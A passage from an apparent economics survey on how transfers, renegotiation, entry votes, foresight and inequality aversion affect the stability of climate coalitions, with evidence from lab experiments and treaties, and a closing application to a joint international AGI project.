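The second negotiation gives members two new ways to keep a region from leaving in the first period. They can threaten to follow an exit with whichever stable second-period agreement is worst for the region that left. They can also promise the second-period surplus to regions that were members from the start. A first-period coalition can then hold if its members' payoffs over both periods add up to at least the sum, over all members, of

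free-rider payoff in the first period + payoff under the worst second-period agreement

The sharing rule that is optimal for a one-off agreement is therefore no longer optimal with renegotiation. That rule lets members divide the surplus in any proportion. With renegotiation, a region that joins only in the second period should get just its free-rider payoff, so that the whole surplus can reward regions that joined earlier.

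If countries negotiate only once, the best stable coalition in this version of STACO has five members: the United States, Eastern Europe, China, India and the fast-growing Asian economies. The table shows how the result changes with the date of the second negotiation. The percentages come from the paper's welfare figures.

| Second negotiation | Members in the first period | Share of possible gain over the century |
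|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 46% |
| After 10 years | 12 | 52% |
| After 20 years | 12 | 59% |
| After 30 years | 11 | 62% |
| After 40 years | 9 | 60% |
| After 50 years | 8 | 57% |
| After 70 years | 6 | 52% |
| After 90 years | 5 | 47% |

If the regions renegotiate early, they have more of the century left to punish a region that left, so the threat of punishment can hold all 12 together. But the large coalition then lasts only 10 or 20 years. In the second period, the best agreement is always the five-member coalition from the one-off game, because there is no later period for punishment. The best compromise is to renegotiate after 30 years, with every region except the European Union in the first agreement.

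In the 30-year case, Japan pays the other members 779 billion dollars during the first period. It would be 650 billion dollars better off in that period as a free rider, and it stays only because of what it would lose later if the threat were carried out.

Renegotiation works much better with well-designed transfers. With a second negotiation after 50 years, the adjusted rule achieves 57 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 25 per cent for a fixed sharing key in an earlier study by the same team. Renegotiation has a smaller effect on the climate than on welfare. When it takes place after 30 years, the reduction in the 2110 stock of carbon dioxide rises from 31 to 38 per cent of what the grand coalition would achieve.

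Weikard and Dellink consider the threat credible because the punishing agreement would itself be stable. But several other agreements would also be stable, and nothing in the model shows why countries would choose the one that hurts a region for something it did decades earlier. The model also leaves out investment in green technology, which Harstad expects short treaties to discourage.

### Votes on entry and several coalitions

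Existing members might also decide who may join. Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, compared open entry with two voting rules, which require either a majority of members or all of them to approve a newcomer. They also allowed several coalitions to exist at once. They used a version of STACO with constant abatement and global benefits of 77 dollars per tonne of carbon, about twice the original value.

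A vote on entry can keep countries out but cannot stop members from leaving, so it helps only coalitions whose members want to stay but that would attract unwanted newcomers. The table shows the best stable outcome under each rule as a share of the possible gain, calculated from the study's welfare figures. The last column uses a fixed key that splits each coalition's gain over no cooperation among its members in proportion to their economic output.

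| Rule | No transfers | Gains divided by economic output |
|---|---|---|
| One coalition, open entry | none stable | 24% |
| One coalition, majority vote | 4% | 24% |
| One coalition, unanimous vote | 6% | 24% |
| Several coalitions, open entry | none stable | none stable |
| Several coalitions, majority vote | none stable | 33% |
| Several coalitions, unanimous vote | 15% | 33% |

The study states that only unanimous voting produces stability without transfers, but in its results one coalition, made up of the former Soviet Union, Brazil and the rest of the world, is also stable under majority voting.

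Several coalitions can achieve more than a single coalition can, because regions that would never accept the main agreement can still cooperate with each other. In the best outcome, the United States forms a coalition with the fast-growing Asian economies and Brazil, the European Union with China, Japan with Eastern Europe, and the other rich countries with the energy exporters. But a second coalition also gives members the option of leaving one coalition for another. With open entry, this makes even the coalition of the European Union and China unstable, although it is stable when only one coalition may exist.

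The benefit of allowing several coalitions also depends on how members divide their gains. If they divide them by population, allowing several coalitions raises the best result from 6 to 21 per cent. If they divide them equally or in favour of poor regions, no set of several coalitions is stable.

In *Measures to Enhance the Success of Global Climate Treaties* (2007), Eyckmans and Finus concluded that such changes to the rules may be as important as transfers. The STACO figures support this only in part. Combining voting with several coalitions raises the result by 15 percentage points without transfers and by 9 with them, while the output key alone raises it by 24.

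In STACO, the almost ideal sharing scheme already stabilises the best single coalition that transfers can hold together, so a vote on entry could only add worse coalitions to the stable ones. The scheme might do better if several coalitions could form, but Finus and colleagues noted that nobody had yet extended it to that case. A scheme that keeps members from leaving to act alone may not keep them from joining a rival coalition.

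### If one exit ends the agreement

Leaving is far less attractive if it ends the whole agreement, as in Chander and Tulkens's approach. In the FAO chapter's example, the members of the grand coalition together have 200,000. Under this rule they would need only 38,000 of it to stay, instead of 326,000.

Chander and Tulkens also consider groups that leave together, using the core, an older concept from cooperative game theory. A division of the grand coalition's worth is in the core if no group of countries could do better by forming its own coalition while everyone else acts alone. Kornek, Lessmann and Tulkens (2014), in *Transferable and non transferable utility implementations of coalitional stability*, point out that identical countries need no transfers to meet this condition. For countries that differ, Chander and Tulkens devised transfers that are sufficient to meet it in a wide class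 of models.

In the earlier example, one large country gains 7 from each unit of abatement and four small ones gain 1 each. Full cooperation costs the five countries 276 more than acting alone. Their formula divides this extra cost in proportion to each country's benefits, so the large country bears seven elevenths and each small one bears one eleventh.

| Payoff | Large country | Each small country |
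|---|---|---|
| In the grand coalition with these transfers | 184.9 | 29.4 |
| After leaving, if the agreement ends | 52.5 | 10.5 |
| After leaving, if the others carry on | 136.5 | 40.5 |

If an exit ends the agreement, everyone does much better by staying. If the others carry on, each small country gains 11.1 by leaving.

The same disagreement appears in CWS. Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens found that transfers could not keep single members from leaving the grand coalition. They also found, according to Kornek and colleagues, that Chander and Tulkens's transfers put full cooperation in the core. Both tests used the same costs and damages, so the opposite answers come from different assumptions about the reaction to an exit.

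The five-country example also shows when each reaction is credible. If a small country leaves, the remaining four are worth 210 together when they continue the agreement and 84 when they all act alone. Ending the agreement would lose them 126 and make the leaver 30 worse off. Transfers can hold these four together, so they have good reason to continue.

If the large country leaves, the four identical small ones are too many for a stable coalition. One of them would leave as well, and the remaining three could continue the agreement. Neither standard assumption holds here, because the agreement loses a second member but doesn't collapse.

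### Countries that foresee further exits

Farsighted countries work out such chains of exits before deciding whether to leave. This foresight can have a large effect even without transfers, as the FAO example shows. Suppose a coalition has five members, each with a payoff of 7,000. If one leaves, the remaining coalition of four is unstable, so a second member leaves. With only three members left in the coalition, the first country to leave gets 6,200, so it would have done better to stay.

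The same reasoning makes a coalition of eight stable. Each member gets 13,600, but if one left, two more would follow and the first would get only 11,800. The grand coalition of ten is still unstable, because the exits would stop at eight members and each country that left would get 26,200 instead of 20,000. Farsighted countries can form stable coalitions of three, five or eight. The closing-the-gap index is 0.76 for the coalition of eight, compared with 0.12 for the coalition of three.

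This result depends heavily on what countries expect each other to do. If one member left the coalition of eight and the other seven carried on, that member would get 20,600, which is 7,000 more than it gets by staying. It stays only if it is confident that others would leave if it did.

Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, apply this idea to a model of economic growth and climate change. They allow several coalitions and let countries leave alone or in groups. A departing group counts as a threat only if it would itself be stable. They identify the stable groups by starting with the smallest possible coalition and working upwards, testing each size against the smaller ones already known to be stable.

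They find that large coalitions can be stable and that coalitions of different sizes can exist side by side. In a simplified version of the model, with only oil and gas as energy sources and very patient governments, they derive the possible sizes exactly. If the world has fewer than 78 countries, each coalition's size is a Tribonacci number (1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24 or 44), where each number from 7 onward is the sum of the three before it. The coalitions also survive if countries can renegotiate their membership.

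Each country in this model consumes or invests exactly what it produces, so no money moves between countries and the larger coalitions come entirely from foresight. Countries can differ in capital, productivity and fuel reserves, but Vosooghi and colleagues chose these differences because they do not affect the decision to join. They assume that a given rise in temperature destroys the same share of output everywhere. Their results therefore do not show how foresight would interact with unequal damages, which were the main influence on which coalitions were stable in STACO.

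### When welfare does not move one for one with money

The tests so far add up payoffs across countries, which makes sense only if a payment raises the recipient's welfare by as much as it lowers the payer's. That is true in CWS and STACO, but in MICA, RICE and WITCH, extra consumption adds less to welfare the more a country already consumes.

Kornek and colleagues propose a test for such models that uses transfers of consumption instead of welfare. The modeller picks any one member and shifts consumption between members, period by period, to make that member as well off as possible while giving every other member at least its free-rider welfare. If the chosen member also reaches its own free-rider welfare, some set of payments can keep the coalition together. Payments must leave every country with positive consumption in every period.

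This makes a difference only in a model with several periods, where the timing of payments matters. In a one-period model, more consumption always means more welfare, so it would be enough to check whether the members' total consumption covers the sum of what each would consume after leaving.

For example, suppose a country's welfare is its consumption in one period multiplied by its consumption in the next. Inside the coalition, one member consumes 10 and then 40, while its partner consumes 40 and then 10, so each has a welfare of 400. Each could get 500 by leaving. If the partner pays 15 in the first period and receives 15 back in the second, both consume 25 in each period and have a welfare of 625, so both are better off staying. Adding up welfare before the transfer would wrongly suggest that the coalition must fail, since its total is 800 and the two countries could get 1,000 by leaving.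 The payment is a loan, so it would help less if countries that left could borrow elsewhere.

Bosetti and colleagues tested coalitions in WITCH by adding up discounted consumption. Kornek and colleagues object that this method ignores how the value of extra consumption changes as a country becomes richer, so it cannot determine whether a coalition is stable. But they report no new coalition sizes and leave open whether applying both methods to the same model would give different results. They also note that the payments in their test would have to continue for the model's entire time span, usually a century or more.

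### Outsiders who pay without joining

Outsiders could help pay for a larger coalition, but each would prefer that another outsider did. *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (Ansink and Withagen, 2016) studies how much support outsiders would still give voluntarily.

Their example has 50 identical countries and the same linear benefits and quadratic costs as the basic algebra, with b and c set to 1. Without support, the stable coalition has three members. In a coalition of four, each member would be 1.5 better off leaving, so the members need 6 in total to stay. When the coalition grows from three to four, each remaining outsider gains 6, so one outsider can pay the whole amount and be no worse off.

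Each additional member costs more. The largest coalition that outsiders can support has 13 members. Supporting it takes 33 countries paying 24 each, which leaves only four that neither join nor pay. Total welfare rises from 2,763 with three members to 9,183 with 13, but full cooperation would bring 62,500. The closing-the-gap index rises from 0.005 to 0.11.

The supporters keep paying because each expects that if it stopped, the coalition would lose a member. In the model, a supporter's loss from that departure exactly equals its payment, so it is indifferent between paying and stopping. Agreements with one to ten additional members are stable, and all countries do better when the number is higher, so countries also have to agree on how many to aim for.

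The result is sensitive to how fast abatement costs rise. Ansink and Withagen make costs proportional to abatement raised to some power, which is 2 in the standard model. If the power is below 1.53 or above 3.61, outsiders do not support any coalition.

Carraro and Siniscalco earlier suggested that support from outsiders could attract many more countries. Ansink and Withagen calculate that this approach would allow up to 34 members in the same example. But it assumes that supporters are committed to paying, even if some would rather stop. Even the smaller coalitions require some commitment, because a country could take the money and then not make the agreed emission cuts.

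### Countries that dislike inequality

In laboratory experiments, people often accept a lower payoff to avoid an unequal outcome. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a way to include this in a player's welfare:

own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Both averages cover all the other players, and a player to whom an average does not apply counts as zero in it. The parameter α measures how much a player dislikes being worse off than others, and β measures how much it dislikes being better off.

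*Coalition Formation with Cooperation-Enhancing Transfers When Players Are Heterogeneous and Inequality-Averse* (2025) combines these preferences with a version of the almost ideal sharing scheme and tests it on data for the 12 regions of RICE. The surplus goes to the members where it would raise the coalition's total welfare most, often the poorest one alone. For example, in a coalition of the European Union, China, India and Africa, Africa receives the entire surplus.

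Unlike selfish countries, countries that dislike inequality care how the weights divide the surplus among the other members. Such a country can gain by joining even with a weight of zero, because its membership helps a poorer country catch up. But giving part of the surplus to a richer member can make others less willing to stay, even if they all receive their free-rider payoffs.

With typical parameters from experiments (α = 0.83 and β = 0.29), the largest stable coalition has only four members. One such coalition, of the United States, China, India and Africa, provides about 18 per cent of the maximum abatement any coalition could achieve. The other sharing rules in the comparison reach at most 5 per cent.

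As α rises, the largest stable coalition grows and then shrinks sharply. It has six members when α is 1.5 or 2, nine when α is 3, and only two when α is 4. At α = 3, the scheme stabilises 104 coalitions, 32 of which have nine members. Dislike of being ahead (β) matters less. Cutting β from 0.29 to 0.05 at α = 3 still leaves 79 stable coalitions, the largest with six members.

These values come from experiments with individuals, and nobody has measured them for governments. The model also treats each region as one person with the region's average income. It therefore leaves out how many people must share a payment, so it probably underestimates the cost of helping a populous poor region catch up.

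### Which assumptions change the result most

The table ranks the changes from largest to smallest effect. Percentages are shares of the possible welfare gain. The ranking is rough because the models differ and the baseline is not always the best available sharing rule.

| Change | Model | Result under the usual rule | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exit ends the agreement | CWS | Grand coalition unstable | Grand coalition stable |
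| Countries foresee further exits | Ten identical countries | 12% | 76% |
| Countries dislike inequality more strongly | RICE data | At most 4 of 12 members | At most 2 to 9 members, depending on α |
| Members renegotiate after 30 years | STACO | 46% | 62% |
| Outsiders pay without joining | Fifty identical countries | 0.5% | 11% |
| Members vote on entry and several coalitions can form | STACO | 24% | 33% |

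Imperfectly transferable welfare is not ranked because Kornek and colleagues give no comparable figures. Voting ranks last because it mostly makes up for a poor sharing rule.

The first two changes each make leaving less attractive by altering how the remaining members respond to an exit, and neither requires anyone to pay more. Inequality aversion could matter almost as much, but whether it helps or hurts cooperation depends on a parameter that nobody has measured for governments. Renegotiation, support from outsiders and voting have smaller effects, and none sustains full cooperation for the whole century.

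## What laboratory experiments and actual treaties show about stabilising transfers

The simulations assume that a country accepts any payment that leaves it slightly better off than it would be outside the coalition. People in laboratory experiments often refuse such offers. Governments have seldom based payments on what a country would gain by staying out. The closest example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and pays developing countries for the cost of complying.

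### Offers that people refuse

Under the almost ideal sharing scheme, a member that gets its free-rider payoff plus one cent has a reason to stay. The ultimatum game tests the same reasoning on two people. One proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A purely selfish proposer would offer almost nothing, and a purely selfish responder would accept it. But Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) note in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* that proposers in experiments consistently offer substantial amounts, partly out of fairness and partly because they fear a refusal.

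If governments behaved like this, the best coalitions would be the first to fail, because they have so little surplus to share. If each member of STACO's best coalition insisted on being half a per cent better off than it would be outside, the surplus of 92 billion dollars would become a shortfall of 36 billion.

Rogna and Vogt (2020), in *Coalition Formation with Optimal Transfers when Players are Heterogeneous and Inequality Averse*, cite such refusals as a reason to include a dislike of inequality in models of climate agreements. Their working paper, an early version of the 2025 simulation with RICE data, involves no human players. They justify applying laboratory results to countries by assuming that negotiators serve a median voter, whose views are in the middle of the electorate, and that this voter dislikes inequality as people in experiments do.

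Few experiments have tested a transfer rule designed to keep members from leaving. In *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision*, McGinty, Milam and Gelves (2012) tested what they call an optimal allocation rule in the laboratory. Rogna and Vogt count this rule among the few transfer schemes that economists have derived from the incentives in the game itself. Any such rule rests on assumptions about how people decide whether to join and how they share a burden, and other experiments examine those decisions.

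### Who joins a coalition in the laboratory

In a simple public-goods game, each player can keep a token worth 1 or contribute it, which gives every player a smaller amount, g. A coalition gains by contributing only if its size multiplied by g is more than 1. Theory predicts that the smallest such coalition will form, because the others would stop contributing if any member left. The coalition would have four members when g is 0.3 but only two when g is 0.6, so a more valuable public good should produce a smaller coalition.

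In *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, Burger and Kolstad (2009) found that coalitions were larger when the public good was worth more. Players also contributed more when they could form a coalition, and less when the return was uncertain.

Theory predicted behaviour more accurately in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm. Few players joined when members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. Asking less of members did not attract more of them, although theory predicted that it would. Membership and contributions both rose when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal was binding on all of them. Finus's simulations with STACO also produced a larger coalition under the lowest binding proposal. The laboratory result suggests that people care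 about how a coalition sets its terms as well as how much they have to contribute.

### Rich and poor players

Gosnell and Tavoni studied unequal players in a game that resembles a climate negotiation. Six players represent countries that together hold £100, representing both their wealth and their emissions. In most groups, two rich players have £30 each and four poor players have £10 each. In every round, each player states the percentage of its money it wants to keep. If the amounts requested total no more than the group's target, everyone keeps what they asked for and the game ends. The target starts at 60 per cent of the £100 and falls by ten percentage points every two rounds. A group that has not agreed after eight rounds keeps only 10 per cent of its money.

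In some groups, the rich players, the poor players or both could first make side deals that set binding limits on what members of their class could demand. No money changed hands in these deals. The table shows how many groups had agreed by each round. The numbers of groups, inferred from the success rates, total 56, or 336 players.

| Endowments and side deals | Groups | By round 2 | By round 4 | By round 8 |
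|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, none | 11 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Unequal, none | 14 | 64% | 79% | 86% |
| Unequal, among the poor | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Unequal, among the rich | 10 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Unequal, among each class | 11 | 55% | 73% | 100% |

There were so few groups that a single group's result changes a success rate by seven to ten percentage points, and Gosnell and Tavoni found no conclusive evidence that side deals helped. Success was more clearly related to what the rich players did. When they made a side deal, they limited themselves to an average of 62 per cent of their money in groups that agreed within two rounds, and 73 per cent in the others. The limits that poor players set did not differ significantly between the two. This is partly because a rich player who gives up another tenth of its money frees £3 for the group, while a poor player frees £1.

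The rich players accepted a somewhat larger burden. In the first round they asked to keep 60 per cent of their money on average, while the poor asked to keep 67 per cent. But the poor partly offset this generosity. For each rich player who kept within the target in one round, the poor players raised their demands by almost four percentage points in the next. Rich players responded to restraint by the poor in much the same way.

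None of these players could leave and still benefit from the others' efforts, because a failed negotiation hurt everyone. The experiment is therefore closer to Chander and Tulkens's assumption that one exit ends the agreement, and it does not test whether people would accept their free-rider payoff.

Laboratory players are mostly students, and they play for sums like these. Their choices can show whether people follow a model's incentives when they know every payoff and the software enforces every promise. If a transfer rule failed even then, we would have little reason to expect governments to make it work. Success would be weaker evidence, because a government has to estimate what it would gain by leaving, persuade its legislature to send money abroad, and trust its successors and its partners to keep paying for decades.

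### The Montreal Protocol: money and trade restrictions together

The Montreal Protocol first required countries to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later to phase them out completely. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, starting in 1990 with a ban on importing CFCs from them.

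China and India had not joined the Montreal Protocol by June 1990, when the parties met in London and agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries would pay into it according to the UN scale of contributions, and it would cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the treaty. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was 160 million dollars and would rise to 240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the protocol. The fund has received more than 4 billion dollars since 1991, and the parties agreed a budget of 965 million for 2024 to 2026.

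Paying a country's incremental costs is more generous than guaranteeing its free-rider payoff. When the almost ideal sharing scheme sets the minimum payment, it subtracts the benefits the country would lose by leaving, and the fund's rule does not. In the earlier example of one large country and four small ones, each small country spends 60 more on abatement inside the grand coalition than it would outside, but it needs only 46 to stay. Covering the full extra cost of all four would take 240, while the minimum payments total 184. The large country would leave rather than pay more than 188, so the Montreal rule would break up a coalition that the smaller payments could hold together.

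The more generous rule was feasible for the ozone treaty because the treaty's benefits were so large. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about 3.6 trillion dollars at a cost of 21 billion. On the same estimates, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if it had made the cuts alone. Incremental costs are also easier to agree on than hypothetical free-rider payoffs, because engineers can estimate what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory.

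The dates only roughly separate the effect of the money from that of the trade restrictions. Mexico, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria all ratified in 1988, two years before the parties agreed on the fund, so money was not essential for every developing country. A country that imported its CFCs had little to gain from staying out if its suppliers would stop selling to it. China and India could make their own CFCs for large home markets and joined only after the offer of money. But the trade restrictions were taking effect in the same years, so the money may not have been enough by itself.

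In the model, a transfer makes staying more attractive by raising what a country gets inside the coalition, and a trade restriction does so by lowering what it gets outside. When a fifth small country joins the coalition in the example, the six members are together 45 short of what they need to stay. If leaving cost each of them 7.5 in lost trade, the shortage would disappear without any additional payment. This is much cheaper than covering the shortage with transfers, provided the members are willing to restrict trade with a country that leaves and bear their own losses from doing so.

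### What Russia's Kyoto allowances bought

Rogna and Vogt count a lighter obligation to cut emissions as a transfer, along with money and technology. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave Russia an especially light one. Russia could emit as much in each year from 2008 to 2012 as it had in 1990, although the collapse of the Soviet economy had already cut its emissions by more than a third. It could sell the unused allowances, which critics called "hot air". These allowances came to more than 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years.

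After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. The industrialised countries that ratified it had to have produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and without these two countries the others reached only 44 per cent. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its managed forests, and in 2004 the European Union made a deal supporting Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified later that year, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

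Under the 55 per cent threshold, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, so Russia could not free-ride by staying out. Its alternative was roughly the payoff with no agreement. Since ratifying required no new cuts, almost any gain would have satisfied the free-rider rule. Russia could ask for more than the minimum because every other member needed it to ratify.

In exchange for the spare allowances given to Russia, the other countries got a treaty in force that bound the European Union, Japan and Canada, but no Russian abatement. Unlike the transfers in the models, spare allowances can even reduce the coalition's total gains, because every tonne that Russia sells lets the buyer emit a tonne more. In practice, few countries wanted the allowances, since the largest potential buyer, the United States, had left. The transfer also did not keep Russia committed for long, as it refused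 to take on a new target for 2013 to 2020.

### Climate finance without the United States

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own emissions target, so membership places little burden on a country. President Trump took the United States out of it for the second time on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025). The country will also leave the underlying UN climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to a second UN notice with the same title (2026).

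No other country has followed the United States out of the coalition, as André Corrêa do Lago, who presided over the 2025 UN climate conference, pointed out in November 2026 (Folha de Pernambuco, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*). But this is weak evidence that the coalition is stable in the economists' sense, because a country that stays can still choose a modest target. The UN Environment Programme expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their promises, about 0.1°C more than it expected a year earlier. It attributes the increase partly to the US withdrawal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

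Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide or mobilise 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020. They met the goal two years late, with 115.9 billion in 2022, and reached 136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). At STACO's average discount rate of 4.2 per cent, a century of payments at the 2024 level would be worth about 3.2 trillion dollars today. STACO's best coalition needs a similar amount, 3.4 trillion, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the OECD's includes private investment and counts loans at face value, although borrowers have to repay them.

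Donors also allocate the money by different criteria from a stabilising transfer, without calculating what each recipient would gain by leaving the agreement. IISD's *USD 100 billion climate finance goal exceeded for 3 years* (2026) reports that most of the money does go to middle-income countries. These include the large emitters that receive payments in STACO. Low-income countries received 9.6 billion dollars in 2024, less than in 2022. About a quarter of the total helps countries adapt to climate change, according to news.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*.

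The goal for 2035 is 300 billion dollars a year, within a wider target of 1.3 trillion from all public and private sources. A Brazilian analysis reported in *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026) projects that, on current trends, funding will fall 840 billion short of the wider target. Public pledges have fallen while the goals have risen. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, calculated that developed countries have pledged only 11.7 billion dollars a year in public money for the next few years, compared with about 40 billion recently. *When It Comes to Climate, Follow the Money* (energysecurityfreedom, 2026), a post on a blog hostile to climate policy, reprints excerpts containing these figures. Most of the old pledges expired in 2025, and Britain is the only major donor country to have made a new one.

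COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, did not reverse the decline. It ended in November 2026 without its planned political pact or a decision on a proposed target of 120 billion dollars for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). An earlier promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 still stands, but countries could not agree on the baseline, the Mail & Guardian reported in *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

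The Multilateral Fund gives each donor an assessed share of a fixed budget. The 300 billion dollar goal is collective, with no agreed national shares, so each donor can leave the shortfall to the others. STACO's best coalition relies on the United States for 23 per cent of its transfers. If Europe had to cover that share too, it would be better off leaving.

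## Which results carry over to a joint AGI project

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and do it more cheaply. In a joint AGI project, several states would develop AGI together and share control and gains.

Researchers have applied the climate-coalition model to other fields. For example, *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) used it to study agreements to reduce space debris. But no published model appears to estimate coalition payoffs for an AGI project the way STACO does for climate regions.

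The nearest published models have only two players. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that can each race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and vary the leader's head start, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control of the AI. Their only number with an empirical basis is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, which they chose in light of surveys of AI researchers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. With two players, any exit ends the cooperation, so neither model can show whether the remaining states would stay together after one left. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* includes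 superpowers and middle powers, but it predicts their strategies in a world without international coordination.

### What the sharing rule needs to know

To apply the almost ideal sharing scheme, members need to know four things.

| | In a climate model | In a joint AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition worth | Avoided damage minus abatement costs | Gains from AGI and from a lower risk of disaster, minus development costs |
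| Free-rider payoff | The benefit of others' abatement at little cost | Anywhere from cheap access to AI to domination by the project's members |
| Means of payment | Money or emission permits | Money, chips, access to AI models, votes |
| Reaction to an exit | By assumption, the others carry on | The others might carry on, disband, race or use force |

Only the development costs have even rough estimates. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that training the largest AI systems of 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, extrapolates a cost of a trillion dollars for the largest training run by the end of the decade. The gains are far less certain. Forethought considers one scenario in which AI matters about as much as electricity did, and another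 in which the economy doubles in size in a year. By comparison, the climate models' estimates of damage in 2100 differ by a factor of six.

Transfers between members could take several forms, some easier to stop than others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing power is easy to measure, that a few suppliers dominate its production, and that suppliers can deny a user access to it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control. A project could therefore cut off a departing member's computing time, but it could not take back a model that the member had already copied.

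Handing over a model may also increase the risk of theft or misuse, which would reduce the project's total gains instead of only redistributing them. Paying states in money avoids this problem, but a state that fears for its security may not accept money as compensation. In that case, adding up payoffs across states would be misleading, as Kornek and colleagues showed for some climate models.

How others react when a member leaves had the largest effect in the climate simulations, and this is especially hard to predict for AGI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between two sides in which either can leave as soon as it detects that the other has defected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a more dangerous reaction. If superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage, rival states would see its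 development as an existential threat that justified espionage and military intervention.

Even with perfect knowledge of costs and risks, it might be impossible to predict a state's payoff from leaving a joint project. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI becomes dangerous when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the risk above the threshold is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms can restrain themselves. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria. If the same is true of states, a state that leaves a project could face either a race or continued restraint, with very different payoffs.

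### Whether outsiders gain or lose

The most important unknown for the size of a stable project is whether it benefits or harms outsiders. In a small example with invented numbers, three states get 0 each if they all act alone. If two cooperate, they earn 4 in total, and if all three cooperate, they earn 8 in total. The table compares a world in which the outsider gains 3 from the pair's work with one in which it loses 2.

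| | Outsider gains 3 | Outsider loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three free-rider payoffs | 9 | −6 |
| Surplus of the three-state project | −1 | 14 |
| Total for all three if only two cooperate | 7 | 2 |

If a state gains 3 by staying out, no division of the 8 can keep all three states in the coalition, because each would want at least 3, or 9 in total. Two states form a stable pair, and the third benefits from their work. This outcome isn't bad, since the three states get 7 in total out of a possible 8.

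If a state that stays out loses 2, any division that gives each state at least −2 is internally stable. An equal split, which gives each state 2⅔, is stable, but so is a division of 5, 5 and −2, which leaves the third state worse off than if there were no project. As in the theorem on negative externalities, states may join only to avoid being left out.

The size of the externality matters as well as its sign. The three states can stay together as long as an outsider would gain no more than 2⅔. Suppose states do not know which world they are in and care only about their average payoff. If they assign a probability of at least one in fifteen to the world in which outsiders lose, the average payoff of leaving is 2⅔ or less, and transfers can hold the project together. The required probability is this low only because the three states already had almost enough to fund those transfers.

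States don't have to agree about the externality either. If one state expects to gain 3 by leaving and the other two each expect to lose 2, the three need a total of −1 to stay and have 8 to share. The state that expects to gain is guaranteed the largest payment, so every state has a reason to sound optimistic about its prospects outside.

A shared risk of disaster also makes leaving less attractive. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control of a superintelligence would harm the developer and its rival alike. Suppose that an exit restarts a race, which adds their 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe, and that each state would lose 10 in a catastrophe. A state that would otherwise gain 3 by leaving then expects to gain only 1.5. The three states need 4.5 in total instead of 9 to stay, so the project can hold. The risk discourages leaving as a trade sanction would, without anyone having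 to impose it, but it deters only governments that believe in it.

If one state's exit ended the whole project, any state that left would get 0. The three-state project would then be stable when outsiders gain. When outsiders lose, this rule would protect the weakest member, because no state would have to accept less than 0 to avoid being left outside.

Suppose instead that one state is far ahead and could keep 7 after leaving. It would need at least 7 of the 8 to stay, so the other two could share at most 1. They might accept that if each would lose 2 outside the project. If each would gain 3 outside, they would need at least 6 between them, and the project would be impossible.

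A leader's strong position can also leave little reason to cooperate. If the leader could earn 7 alone and the other two could still earn 4 together, the three states would earn 11 in total, compared with 8 in the joint project. Superadditivity would fail, and the project would leave them 3 worse off. The project is worthwhile only if the other two can earn no more than 1 without the leader.

### Two models of joint research

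Economists who study companies have modelled both kinds of externality in joint research. Eyckmans and Finus cite a 1995 model by Poyago-Theotoky and a 1998 model by Yi. In both, identical firms first decide whether to join a research coalition. The coalition then chooses how much research to do to lower its members' production costs. All firms, including the members, then compete in the market.

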